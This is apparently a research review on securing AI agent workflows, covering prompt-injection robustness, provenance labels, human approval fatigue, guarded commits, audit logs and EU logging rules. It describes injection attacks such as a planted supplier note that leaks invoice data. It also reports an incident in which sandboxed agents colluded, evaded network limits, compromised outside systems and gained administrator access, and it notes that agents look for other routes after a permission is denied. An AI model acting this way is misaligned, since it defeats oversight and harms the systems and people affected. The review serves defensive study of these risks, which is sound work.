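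Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers did not exhaust the models' weaknesses during the contest. General ability, measured by a science test, was only weakly related to robustness.

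The contest tested neither GPT-5.5 nor Fable 5, so it does not settle the matter for them. It also made attacks easier than usual, since participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. But later results support the reply. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports tests of three versions of GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5, working as agents. Attacks hidden in the content they processed succeeded 2.9% to 3.8% of the time on average. Success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. OpenAI reconstructed the contest and found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in 13%.

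A low rate of successful injection may be good enough if mistakes are easy to reverse. Willison (2026) thinks training has made injection much harder but still advises against deploying an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage. He notes that 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out a more sophisticated attack succeeding. On this view, an agent that drafts replies for staff might rely on the model's resistance to injection, but an agent that sends payments should not.

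Better models also cannot make up for missing information. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt imagine two cases in which a model reads the same text, written in one case by someone with the authority to request an action and in the other by an attacker. A deterministic defence that considers only the text and the user's request must treat both cases alike, so it either allows the attack or blocks the legitimate action. To tell them apart, the defence needs a reliable record of who wrote the text, which software outside the model has to keep.

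A different objection is that capable models will eventually defeat any software that confines them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, when some of the models' safeguards were switched off. Agents in separate sandboxes communicated with each other and got past network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them. The paper concludes that the controls were incomplete, because the shared service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf and let supposedly isolated runs exchange data. This diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every connection between agents before the agents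 do.

### When one approved workflow calls another

Workflows can launder data in the same way, even without a planning model. Suppose the kettle retailer approves a workflow, `compensate(customer, amount)`, so that staff can make goodwill payments. The reviewers assume that staff will choose the amount. Later, the retailer approves a complaints workflow in which a quarantined model extracts the amount a customer is asking for, and code passes it to `compensate`. Each workflow passed its own review, but together they let a customer decide how much the retailer pays.

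The shop can prevent this by recording the origin of each value and stating which origins each field accepts. If `amount` must come from staff or the order record, the executor will reject the call from the complaints workflow and send the case to a person. The executor must check every call, including calls from other approved workflows. It must also assign the origin labels itself, because an untrusted agent could otherwise declare its own, as *DelegateGuard* (2026) warns.

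An approval can also carry untrusted influence. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a case in which a compliance agent takes in a planted instruction and passes a tainted approval to the orchestrator. If the retailer's refund workflow accepted the word "approved" from another agent, anyone who could influence that agent could trigger a refund. The refund workflow should therefore run its own checks on the return and on earlier refunds, whatever the calling workflow reports.

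Results also need checking when they are returned. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that in several AssetOpsBench runs, a child agent could not get the data its parent requested and returned data for a different machine or period instead. The parent then used that data without noticing the difference. A lookup workflow that couldn't find order 4417 might similarly return the customer's latest order. If the result includes the order number, the calling workflow's code can compare it with the requested number and stop if they differ.

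## Human approval and the audit record

An executor that blocks an action can refer the decision to a person instead of abandoning the task, as the kettle retailer does when a customer's complaint sets the amount of compensation. The outcome then depends on how well that person decides and whether the executor does exactly what they approved.

### Approving a workflow, an action or a piece of data

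A member of staff can approve the refund workflow once, before anyone uses it, and every later refund runs under that approval. She can instead approve each action, such as a payment of £40 for order 4417. She can also vouch for a piece of data, which is called endorsement. Endorsing an email changes its label from untrusted to trusted, so the planning model can read it and still take consequential actions.

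| What she approves | What then runs without asking her | What a mistake allows |
|---|---|---|
| A workflow | Every later run | The same error in every run |
| An action | That action | One wrong action |
| A piece of data | Whatever the planning model requests after reading it | Any planted instruction that the agent's tools can carry out |

Some agents ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. The approval covers a single task and does little to limit the agent unless software enforces the plan.

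### How often reviewers miss a dangerous command

Most of the evidence on repeated approval comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who saw that many prompts may also have differed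 in other ways.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting "auto mode", which replaces manual approval with a language model that reviews the agent's commands. The model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both reviewers would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

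Auto mode relies on a model's judgement rather than a fixed rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its user's authorisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

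Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and easier to understand. But users can also reject a plan over taste, so the gap does not show that people are better at finding security problems in plans.

Many users turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

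*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. A designer who makes a permission permanent after ten approvals could therefore be counting approvals given out of fatigue as consent.

Designers can reduce the number of approval prompts by limiting what a command can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from Anthropic that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Automatic approval is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the only alternative to prompting in commercial products is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control.

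### Harmful actions that look ordinary

An alert reviewer can also approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, recipient and filename are acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's restriction.

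The researchers had 80 volunteers judge requests like this one, with 20 people using each of four versions of the approval screen. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
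| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, the statement of combined effect included the attachment's source (raw invoice rows) and the recipient the agent would send it to (the auditor), but not the fact that this broke the rule. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from the statement is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests both with and without the statement.

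Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They were probably more alert than usual because half of the requests were harmful, whereas in ordinary work a reviewer might see hundreds of legitimate requests before a harmful one.

The statement comes from software that records which data went into each file. When Hossain and colleagues let this software block actions by itself, harmful actions by an agent built on a small Llama model fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and legitimate completions fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Code can handle many of these cases without a reviewer. But when the software received only part of the record and blocked every uncertain case, legitimate completion dropped to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person with a statement of what evidence is missing.

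### Rules that people set in advance

If people could set their permission preferences once, they would face fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

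One group approved every action. Another answered only the requests a model passed on to them. A third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

The standing rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the group using them blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. People who were asked about every action blocked 60%, and those who had the model's help blocked 54%. The group with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

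The approval rate was high partly because people who had chosen "never" were not asked. That cannot explain why the group as a whole blocked less. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group only. Some of the unrequested actions were also arguably welcome. For example, all 31 people in the standing-rules group who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes.

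These results are not evidence against workflows that an organisation approves in advance. If an organisation approves a refund workflow that never pays new accounts, it has already decided how to handle those payments, whereas a rule to ask for approval leaves the decision to a person each time.

### Counting human interventions

Designers who want to save a reviewer's attention for the cases that need it have to measure how often an agent asks. Aashish Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, propose two measures in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Suppose a test has $n$ tasks, $C$ is the set of tasks the agent completes, and $v_i$ is the number of human interventions in task $i$. Then

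$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i \in C} v_i, \qquad \mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{|\{\, i \in C : v_i \le k \,\}|}{n}.$$

HITL stands for "human in the loop", and TCR for "task completion rate". The load is the total number of interventions on completed tasks. TCR@$k$ is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ interventions each, so TCR@0 is the share completed with no human help.

The two measures need to be read together because an agent can lower its load by completing fewer tasks. Both count every intervention equally, even though endorsing a ten-page document takes more work than approving a £40 payment.

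Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the value of endorsement with an email containing a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. If the planning model reads the email as untrusted data, its context becomes untrusted, and a person has to approve each of the ten actions. If a person endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the actions run without further approval. The task then needs one intervention instead of ten, so it counts towards TCR@1 instead of only TCR@10.

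Endorsing the whole email at once is dangerous if its list is malicious. Suppose an attacker has added an item asking the agent to share a client folder with an outside address. Once someone endorses the email, the label check will allow the sharing, because a trusted context also permits the agent to send private data to new recipients. If each action required separate approval, the reviewer would see the sharing request by itself, though perhaps after several harmless ones.

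Endorsement therefore suits text that a person can read in full. The approval screen has to show exactly what the model will receive, including characters that are normally invisible. A quarantined model could also extract the ten items so the person endorses a short list instead of a long email.

### What PRUDENTIA gains

Kolluri and colleagues built these ideas into PRUDENTIA, an agent based on FIDES, the Microsoft system that labels data and checks each tool call. In FIDES, the planning model is not given the rules that the software enforces, so it may read untrusted data unnecessarily and then have its next action blocked. PRUDENTIA gives the model the label of its context and the policy on each tool. Before revealing a hidden value, the model is supposed to give a reason for needing it and list the tool calls it expects to make next. It can then request endorsement, or read the value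 as untrusted if no consequential action will follow. Ordinary code still enforces the policies, so a poor plan leads to extra approvals but does not weaken the checks.

The table gives average results on the AgentDojo benchmark. The interventions are totals across all completed tasks.

| Model | FIDES, tasks completed without help | PRUDENTIA, tasks completed without help | FIDES, interventions | PRUDENTIA, interventions |
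|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline claims are a gain of up to 9 percentage points in tasks completed without help, with o3-mini, and up to 1.9 times fewer interventions, with o4-mini. With GPT-5 the gains were larger, at 15.6 points and 5.7 times fewer interventions. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both measures, so the design seems to need a model that can reason about the rules. PRUDENTIA also cost about twice as much per task as FIDES with GPT-4o, the only model with complete cost figures.

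On the WASP web tests, PRUDENTIA needed no interventions and blocked every attack. The only ordinary tasks in those tests were commenting on a post and upvoting one, and neither requires the planning model to read what strangers have written. Kolluri and colleagues say FIDES performs similarly on these tasks.

No people took part in these experiments. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop any attack. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that standard. The assumption matters less when an agent rarely asks for approval, which is a reason to reduce interventions, but the zero attack success rate on AgentDojo still depends on a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

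### An unfair comparison between restricted and unrestricted agents

Kolluri and colleagues also object to how earlier studies measured how much security restrictions reduce task completion. Those studies gave restricted agents no human help, so any action that broke a policy failed. They compared these agents with unrestricted agents whose actions all ran, as if a person had approved each one. In one such comparison, FIDES completed 61% of tasks and an unprotected agent completed 84%.

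With o3-mini, FIDES completed more AgentDojo tasks than an ordinary agent only when the ordinary agent couldn't rely on human approval. FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks with no approvals. The ordinary agent completed 62.5% with unlimited approvals, but only 24.3% without human help if every consequential action needed approval.

The objection is sound for a company that would otherwise require approval for every consequential action, but weaker for the many users who turn approvals off. Their unrestricted agent does complete 62.5% of tasks without interruption, but they give up protection. Human review still has a purpose when there are fewer security prompts because, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge, label checks cannot catch a model that misunderstands the task.

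### Tying an approval to the action

An approval doesn't constrain an agent that can act without it or change the action afterwards. In older software, the person who approved a change to a program often merged it with her own login, so the same person gave the approval and had the authority to act on it. An agent may instead hold the merge credential itself while a person reviews the change on another screen.

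Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that puts the two back together. It works as follows for an irreversible action:

1. Software checks that every path through the workflow to the action includes the right kind of approval step. It also fixes which version of the approval policy applies.
2. The workflow gathers the evidence that this policy requires and saves a fixed copy. For a refund, this might be the order, the return record and the proposed payment.
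3. The reviewer sees that copy and approves, edits or rejects the action.
4. Software adds the decision and its evidence to a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The entry includes a hash of the approved item, a short fingerprint that changes if the item does.
5. The executor, which alone holds the credential, compares the ledger entry with the action it is about to perform.

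The executor acts only if four conditions hold. The run must have passed through the required approval step. The decision must belong to the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start. The item must have the same hash as the approved one. If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it must also meet the conditions for using that approval or rule.

If an agent changed an approved £40 refund to £400, the hash would no longer match and the executor would reject the payment. The executor can also use each approval only once per run. If the payment service doesn't respond, the executor retries with the same identifying key, so a service that supports such keys can detect the repeat and avoid paying twice.

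All of this fails if the agent can reach the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools typically run terminal commands with the user's own credentials within reach. Their design does not block this access, and they assume that someone has already done so.

### What the replay of 271,035 traces tested

To reduce repeated work, the system can reuse an earlier decision when the policy and relevant evidence match and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. It can also approve some cases by rule, such as changes that affect only documentation. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated both methods on 271,035 public records of past decisions.

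| Type of decision | Records | Reviews avoided | Avoided reviews that people had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by agents | 33,056 | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Machine-translated Wikipedia articles | 236,532 | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | About 38% |

Reuse worked poorly for writing suggestions, perhaps because the software matched the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion itself. A writer could accept one suggestion and reject a different one in the same place. Much of the disagreement over translations came from one rule that skipped review of short, supposedly low-risk passages. People had decided differently in about 63% of the cases this rule added, and the records made the faulty rule easy to identify.

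The replay also reproduced the stored hash for all 252,386 items that had one, which shows that software can rebuild the approved items from the records. But the replay carried out no real actions, and the public records contained no proof of any reviewer's authority, so the result does not show that the design stops an agent from acting without approval. The researchers also did not compare the design with an approval system in use. A separate test correctly sorted 999 artificial workflow plans into valid and faulty ones, but it covered only the check for missing or misplaced approval steps.

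### What a useful record contains

For the kettle refund, a useful record would let an investigator reconstruct both the payment and the reasons for it:

- the workflow's name and version, and the version of the policy
- each argument and its source, such as an order number from the customer's email and an amount from the order record
- the result of each check, including the check for an earlier refund
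- the evidence the reviewer saw, her identity and authority, her decision and its time
- the hash of the approved action and the payment service's response

The record should include refusals too. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to do a task after a user denies permission. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has just refused a £150 refund has more reason to question two requests for £75. Claude Code's auto mode applies a crude version of this idea by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

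A record this detailed can expose sensitive data. Saving everything the reviewer saw may mean keeping a customer's address, bank details or remarks about her health, and a ledger that forbids changes makes them hard to delete. The retailer can keep the evidence in a separate store with tighter access and a deletion date, and put only a hash of it in the ledger. After deletion, the retailer can use the hash to check that a surviving copy is genuine, but not to restore the evidence.

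Hashing alone does not hide short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, so an attacker who obtained its plain hash could try them all. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The log also contains untrusted data, so an agent that later reads it to investigate a complaint could encounter an instruction planted in the original email.

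A complete log records what happened and who approved it, but not whether the approval was right. In Anthropic's test, a perfect log would have contained 910 approvals of dangerous commands. A company can learn more about whether approvals are right by having a second person review a sample of decisions, or by occasionally showing reviewers a harmless test request that they ought to reject.

### The EU's logging duty

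The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the main logging requirement of the European Union's AI Act: "High-risk AI systems shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Under *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

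The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. The amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as tools that screen job applicants. The date for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

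The kettle retailer's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but an assistant that ranks job applicants probably would. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events, but unlike a guarded commit, it does not make any action wait for a valid approval.

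## What deployed workflows contain and where they fail

Few publicly shared workflows make an action wait for human approval. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates that use a language model on n8n, a platform where users build workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. In 68.3% of the templates, the model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, with no sign of human approval on the way. The researchers found an approval step in only 2.8%.

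The models in these templates mostly read and write text. Their main task was generating text in 31% of templates, extracting information in 18%, and planning and carrying out several steps in 17%. Only 23% of the workflows ran in a single straight line. Most of the others had branches, loops or several separate parts.

### Tracing model output to outside actions

n8n stores each workflow as a file that lists its blocks, their settings and their connections. Tang and colleagues' software read these files without running the workflows. From each block that called a model, it followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for a block that could affect an outside service. A path was direct if the model's block connected straight to the action. Otherwise, the software noted whether the path passed through a block that branches, parses or validates, or through a human approval step.

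A workflow can contain several such paths, but each workflow received only one label. It was labeled "human-gated" if any path went through a person, "logic-gated" if none did but at least one went through logic, and direct if all its paths were direct.

| How model output reaches an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through logic or validation | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
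| Through a person | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

This labelling can make workflows look better protected than they are. A template that asks a manager before publishing an article, but also emails customers automatically, would count as human-gated. The share of workflows with a direct path is therefore at least 26.52%, since those in the two gated groups may also contain one. "Logic" also includes much more than safety checks, so a block that only sorts messages by language would make a workflow logic-gated.

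Other choices may make the templates look less protected than they are. The software detected human control only from specific approval blocks or explicit phrases such as "wait for approval", so it could miss approval steps with other names. The definition of an outside action also includes saving a draft reply in Gmail, which a person still has to send.

The researchers inspected 200 of the workflows by hand and confirmed that the software had traced their paths correctly. The counts are therefore a fair description of the templates but weaker evidence about companies' live systems. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and a company may add approval steps before using one. The files also contain no record of what happened when anyone ran the workflows.

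### Error handling that lets the workflow continue

Only 1,829 of the templates (30%) used any of n8n's error-handling features, and 684 (11%) had error handling that the researchers could tie to a model's output. Their software followed the connections backwards from each error handler and counted the handlers from which it reached a model before reaching an outside tool or another handler.

The most common settings let the workflow continue after an error, retry the failed step, or pass on a result even when the normal output is missing. Blocks that stop the workflow with an error and blocks that start a separate error workflow each made up about 2% of the handlers.

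Continuing after a failed step can be more dangerous than stopping. Suppose the kettle retailer's workflow looks for an earlier refund, the lookup fails, and the workflow continues with an empty result. The next step may treat that result as "no earlier refund" and pay the customer a second time.

These settings also respond mainly to steps that break, so the workflow continues if a model returns the wrong amount in the right format.

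### Valid values that are wrong

One of the n8n templates processes invoices that staff upload to Slack. Software extracts the text, and Claude picks out fields such as the supplier and the amount due. Code tidies the output, standardizes the numbers, checks for duplicates and looks for a matching database record. The result determines what the workflow does next.

Suppose a new invoice is for £1,280 but the model reads £128.

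| Check | What it compares | Result for £128 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The value with the expected type | Passes, because 128 is a number |
| Duplicates | The invoice with other uploaded invoices | Passes, because no other invoice matches |
| Database match | The extracted details with existing records | Finds no record, so treats the invoice as new |

None of these checks compares the amount with the original invoice. Tang and colleagues note that the checks mainly catch malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous output. The template includes human review of ambiguous cases, but an amount of £128 would not count as ambiguous.

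A misread amount can also cause the duplicate check to miss a duplicate. If the supplier resends the invoice and the model reads it correctly the second time, a check that includes the amount will treat the two copies as different invoices.

Comparing the amount with a purchase order would catch the error.

### Choosing the wrong approved workflow

A model can also choose an approved workflow that is wrong for the request. If it chooses "refund" for a customer who wanted an exchange, every later step still runs as its reviewers intended.

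Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested this kind of choice in a contact-centre company's process for setting up new employees. A model chose one of three levels of compliance checking: standard, enhanced or human approval. The company's policy required human approval for managers and contractors with high data access. The company made up 166 employee profiles to resemble its real cases, and 43 of them met this condition.

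In the researchers' design, code calculates the minimum level that the policy allows for each employee. If $\pi(e)$ is the model's choice for employee $e$ and $r(e)$ is the minimum, the level the system uses is

$$g(e) = \max(\pi(e),\, r(e)),$$

where $\max$ selects the stricter of the two. If the model's output is invalid, the system falls back on a rule-based choice. The final level therefore cannot be less strict than the policy requires, whatever the model proposes.

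| Setup | Required approvals missed | Unnecessary approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no minimum | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with minimum | 0 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, no minimum | 0 of 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with minimum | 0 of 43 | 8 |

Without the minimum, Qwen2.5 chose "enhanced", one level too low, for all 43 employees. Its overall accuracy on whether a case needed approval was still 74%, because the other 123 employees did not need it. A company that monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss the failure.

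The prompt did not include the policy, which helps explain Qwen2.5's result. Both models were also small, with about eight billion parameters each. A stronger model with the rule in its prompt would probably do much better. No approvals were missed with the minimum in place because the same policy set both the minimum and the correct answers. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could have made this decision without a model. In one run, the code raised Qwen2.5's choice for 143 of the 166 employees, so it was already making most of the decisions.

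The minimum cannot correct a choice that is too strict. The eight unnecessary approvals that remained with Llama 3.1 would add work for reviewers, who may already be tired of prompts.

The method also works only for options that run from lenient to strict. In the same study, the model chose each employee's role profile without this protection, and Qwen2.5 agreed with the rule-based choice only about half the time. Refunds and exchanges have no order of strictness either, so the kettle retailer could instead tell the customer what it is about to do, such as "refund £40 for order 4417", and let her object before it pays.

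### Faults in how the steps connect

A workflow can also fail because its designer connected the steps badly. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 open-source frameworks for building agent workflows and found that 783 described faults in workflow logic. Roughly three quarters of these faults would not show up in a diagram of the steps and connections, because they depended on how the steps behave, such as when two steps write to the same place at once. Someone who approves a workflow by looking at its diagram could therefore miss most of these faults.

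The researchers built a tool, APSIS, that looks for known kinds of fault before a workflow runs. On a benchmark of 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in 21 open-source projects, and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all of them.

One of these workflows had a reviewer, but its final revision went out without passing that review. In another project, separate customers shared a memory store because the program had fixed the choice of store when it built the workflow. In an example workflow from NVIDIA, several steps wrote summaries to the same list at once, which could lose a summary or crash the run.

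Loops without an exit can be expensive. Chen and colleagues base one example on a reported incident in which two steps kept passing work to each other, which cost $47,000. The report comes from a developer's blog post, so it is weaker evidence than the faults that maintainers confirmed.

Errors can be hard to trace to their source. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 307 failed runs of ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms similar to n8n. More than half of the failures began at a step that a model performed, and very few began in ordinary code. In 32% of the failures, the error became visible at a different step from the one that caused it. In one example, a travel assistant produced a plan that exceeded the user's time limit because the prompt for an earlier planning step did not tell the model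 to consider such limits. The user had to trace the error back through seven connections to find the cause.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found a different pattern in 1,196 failure records from GitHub, where problems with tools, programming interfaces and infrastructure were more prominent. The sources of the data may explain much of the difference. Ma and colleagues produced 293 of their 307 failures by running tests and judging the results, which reveals wrong answers even when every step runs. Developers are more likely to report a visible breakdown than an error they may never notice, such as a workflow recording £128 instead of £1,280.

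### Fixed workflows and free agents with the same tools

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed, hand-written workflows with free agents on 19 benchmarks. The free agents had the same tools but chose their own steps, and both designs used DeepSeek-V3.1. The costs below are for 100 tasks.

| Benchmark | Workflow score | Free agent score | Workflow cost | Free agent cost |
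|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 87% | 69% | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Financial questions (FinQA) | 75% | 32% | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Tax rules (RuleArena) | 50% | 15% | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 52% | 56% | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Average of all 19 | 64% | 56% | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The free agent scored higher on seven of the 19 benchmarks. One of the seven was retail customer service, the closest to the kettle retailer's work. Its lead there was four percentage points, which could be due to chance.

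The comparison probably favours the workflows. The researchers tuned each one on practice data, while the free agent used a default prompt. The agent also lost points for frequent errors in its tool calls, which newer models may make less often. Many of the benchmarks were reasoning problems that needed no outside tools. With carefully written prompts, single model calls without tools averaged 56%, the same as the free agent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that workflows save money than that they are more accurate on tasks with consequential actions. The study did not measure how often either design took a harmful action.

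García-Carrasco and colleagues compared compiled workflows to an agent. The agent failed only one task, in which it changed the phone alarms correctly but returned a time when the test expected no answer.

Kumar and colleagues also had software write and improve workflows. On eight tasks, the best of these methods scored 76% on average, compared with 55% for the handwritten workflows. But some of the generated workflows had hundreds of steps and ignored the tools the researchers had provided. Most of these still worked on new cases, but a person would struggle to review one before approving it.

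### Requests that fit no workflow

Every fixed workflow will eventually receive a request its designer did not foresee. The opinion piece *How a structured workflow can rein in AI’s rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) advises companies to decide beforehand what should happen when a model is uncertain or fails. One of the n8n templates does this for approvals by escalating a request to a manager if nobody answers it in time.

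A workflow may also fail to recognise that a request is outside its scope. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled workflows from a single example, the ones for alarms and songs failed most of their tasks but passed 59 and 54 of 80 individual checks, respectively. They had done part of each job correctly, and a partly correct change can be harder to notice than a refusal.

The researchers suggest sending a request to a compiled workflow if one fits and to an agent otherwise, but they have not tested this. Attackers could reach the less restricted agent by writing a request that matches no workflow, so the agent needs limits at least as strict as those on the workflows.

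The number of exceptions can remain high. At Azure, agents without fixed steps still handled about a quarter of network incidents after eight months.

When people handle the exceptions, they can account for most of the cost. Suppose a workflow costs 1p per request, 5% of requests need a member of staff, and each of those costs £4 in staff time. The average cost per request is

$$£0.01 + 0.05 \times £4 = £0.21.$$

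Staff time makes up 95% of that cost. Cutting exceptions from 5% to 4% would save 4p per request, four times as much as making the workflow free.

### Keeping workflows up to date

Workflows can stop working when other software changes, as one of Azure's did after a firmware update. Chen and colleagues note that the frameworks themselves change quickly and that the rules for running a workflow can differ between releases, so they tied each workflow in their benchmark to a particular version.

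Updating a workflow can also affect runs that have already started. One fault APSIS found let a program resume a paused run using saved data from a workflow with a different structure. At the kettle retailer, a programmer might add a new check to the workflow while a refund is waiting for approval. If the refund then resumes at a step past the new check, it will skip the check. The executor can prevent this by finishing each run on the version it started on, or by restarting it on the new one.

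An approved step can gain new effects when another part of the system changes. *World of Workflows* (2026) describes business systems in which a single action sets off a chain of updates in other tables. The advanced models it tested had trouble predicting these effects. A person reviewing a workflow may have the same trouble, especially if another team adds one of the automatic updates after the review.

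None of these studies measured the staff time spent on upkeep. *FlowScout* (2026) states, as background rather than as a measurement, that building a workflow for a particular field requires substantial expertise and repeated debugging.

The cost of human time can easily exceed the savings from using fewer tokens. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests, building a workflow cost only 6 to 13 cents, including the recorded runs, and each use saved about a quarter of a cent. If reviewing the workflow took $10 of a person's time, the workflow would need about 3,800 uses to pay for itself instead of a few dozen. Each change that required another $10 review would add about as many uses to that total. Compilation can still be worthwhile for a common request, or for speed and control, but it may save little in model costs.

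### Staff who work around the system

If a workflow is too narrow or too slow, staff may stop using it. An employee at the kettle retailer might refund a customer through the bank's website because the workflow cannot pay a new account. The payment would skip the workflow's checks and would not appear in its log.

None of the workflow studies above measured how often this happens. The closest evidence is that many Claude Code users turn off permission checks, but doing this on their own computers is easier than getting around a company's payment system.

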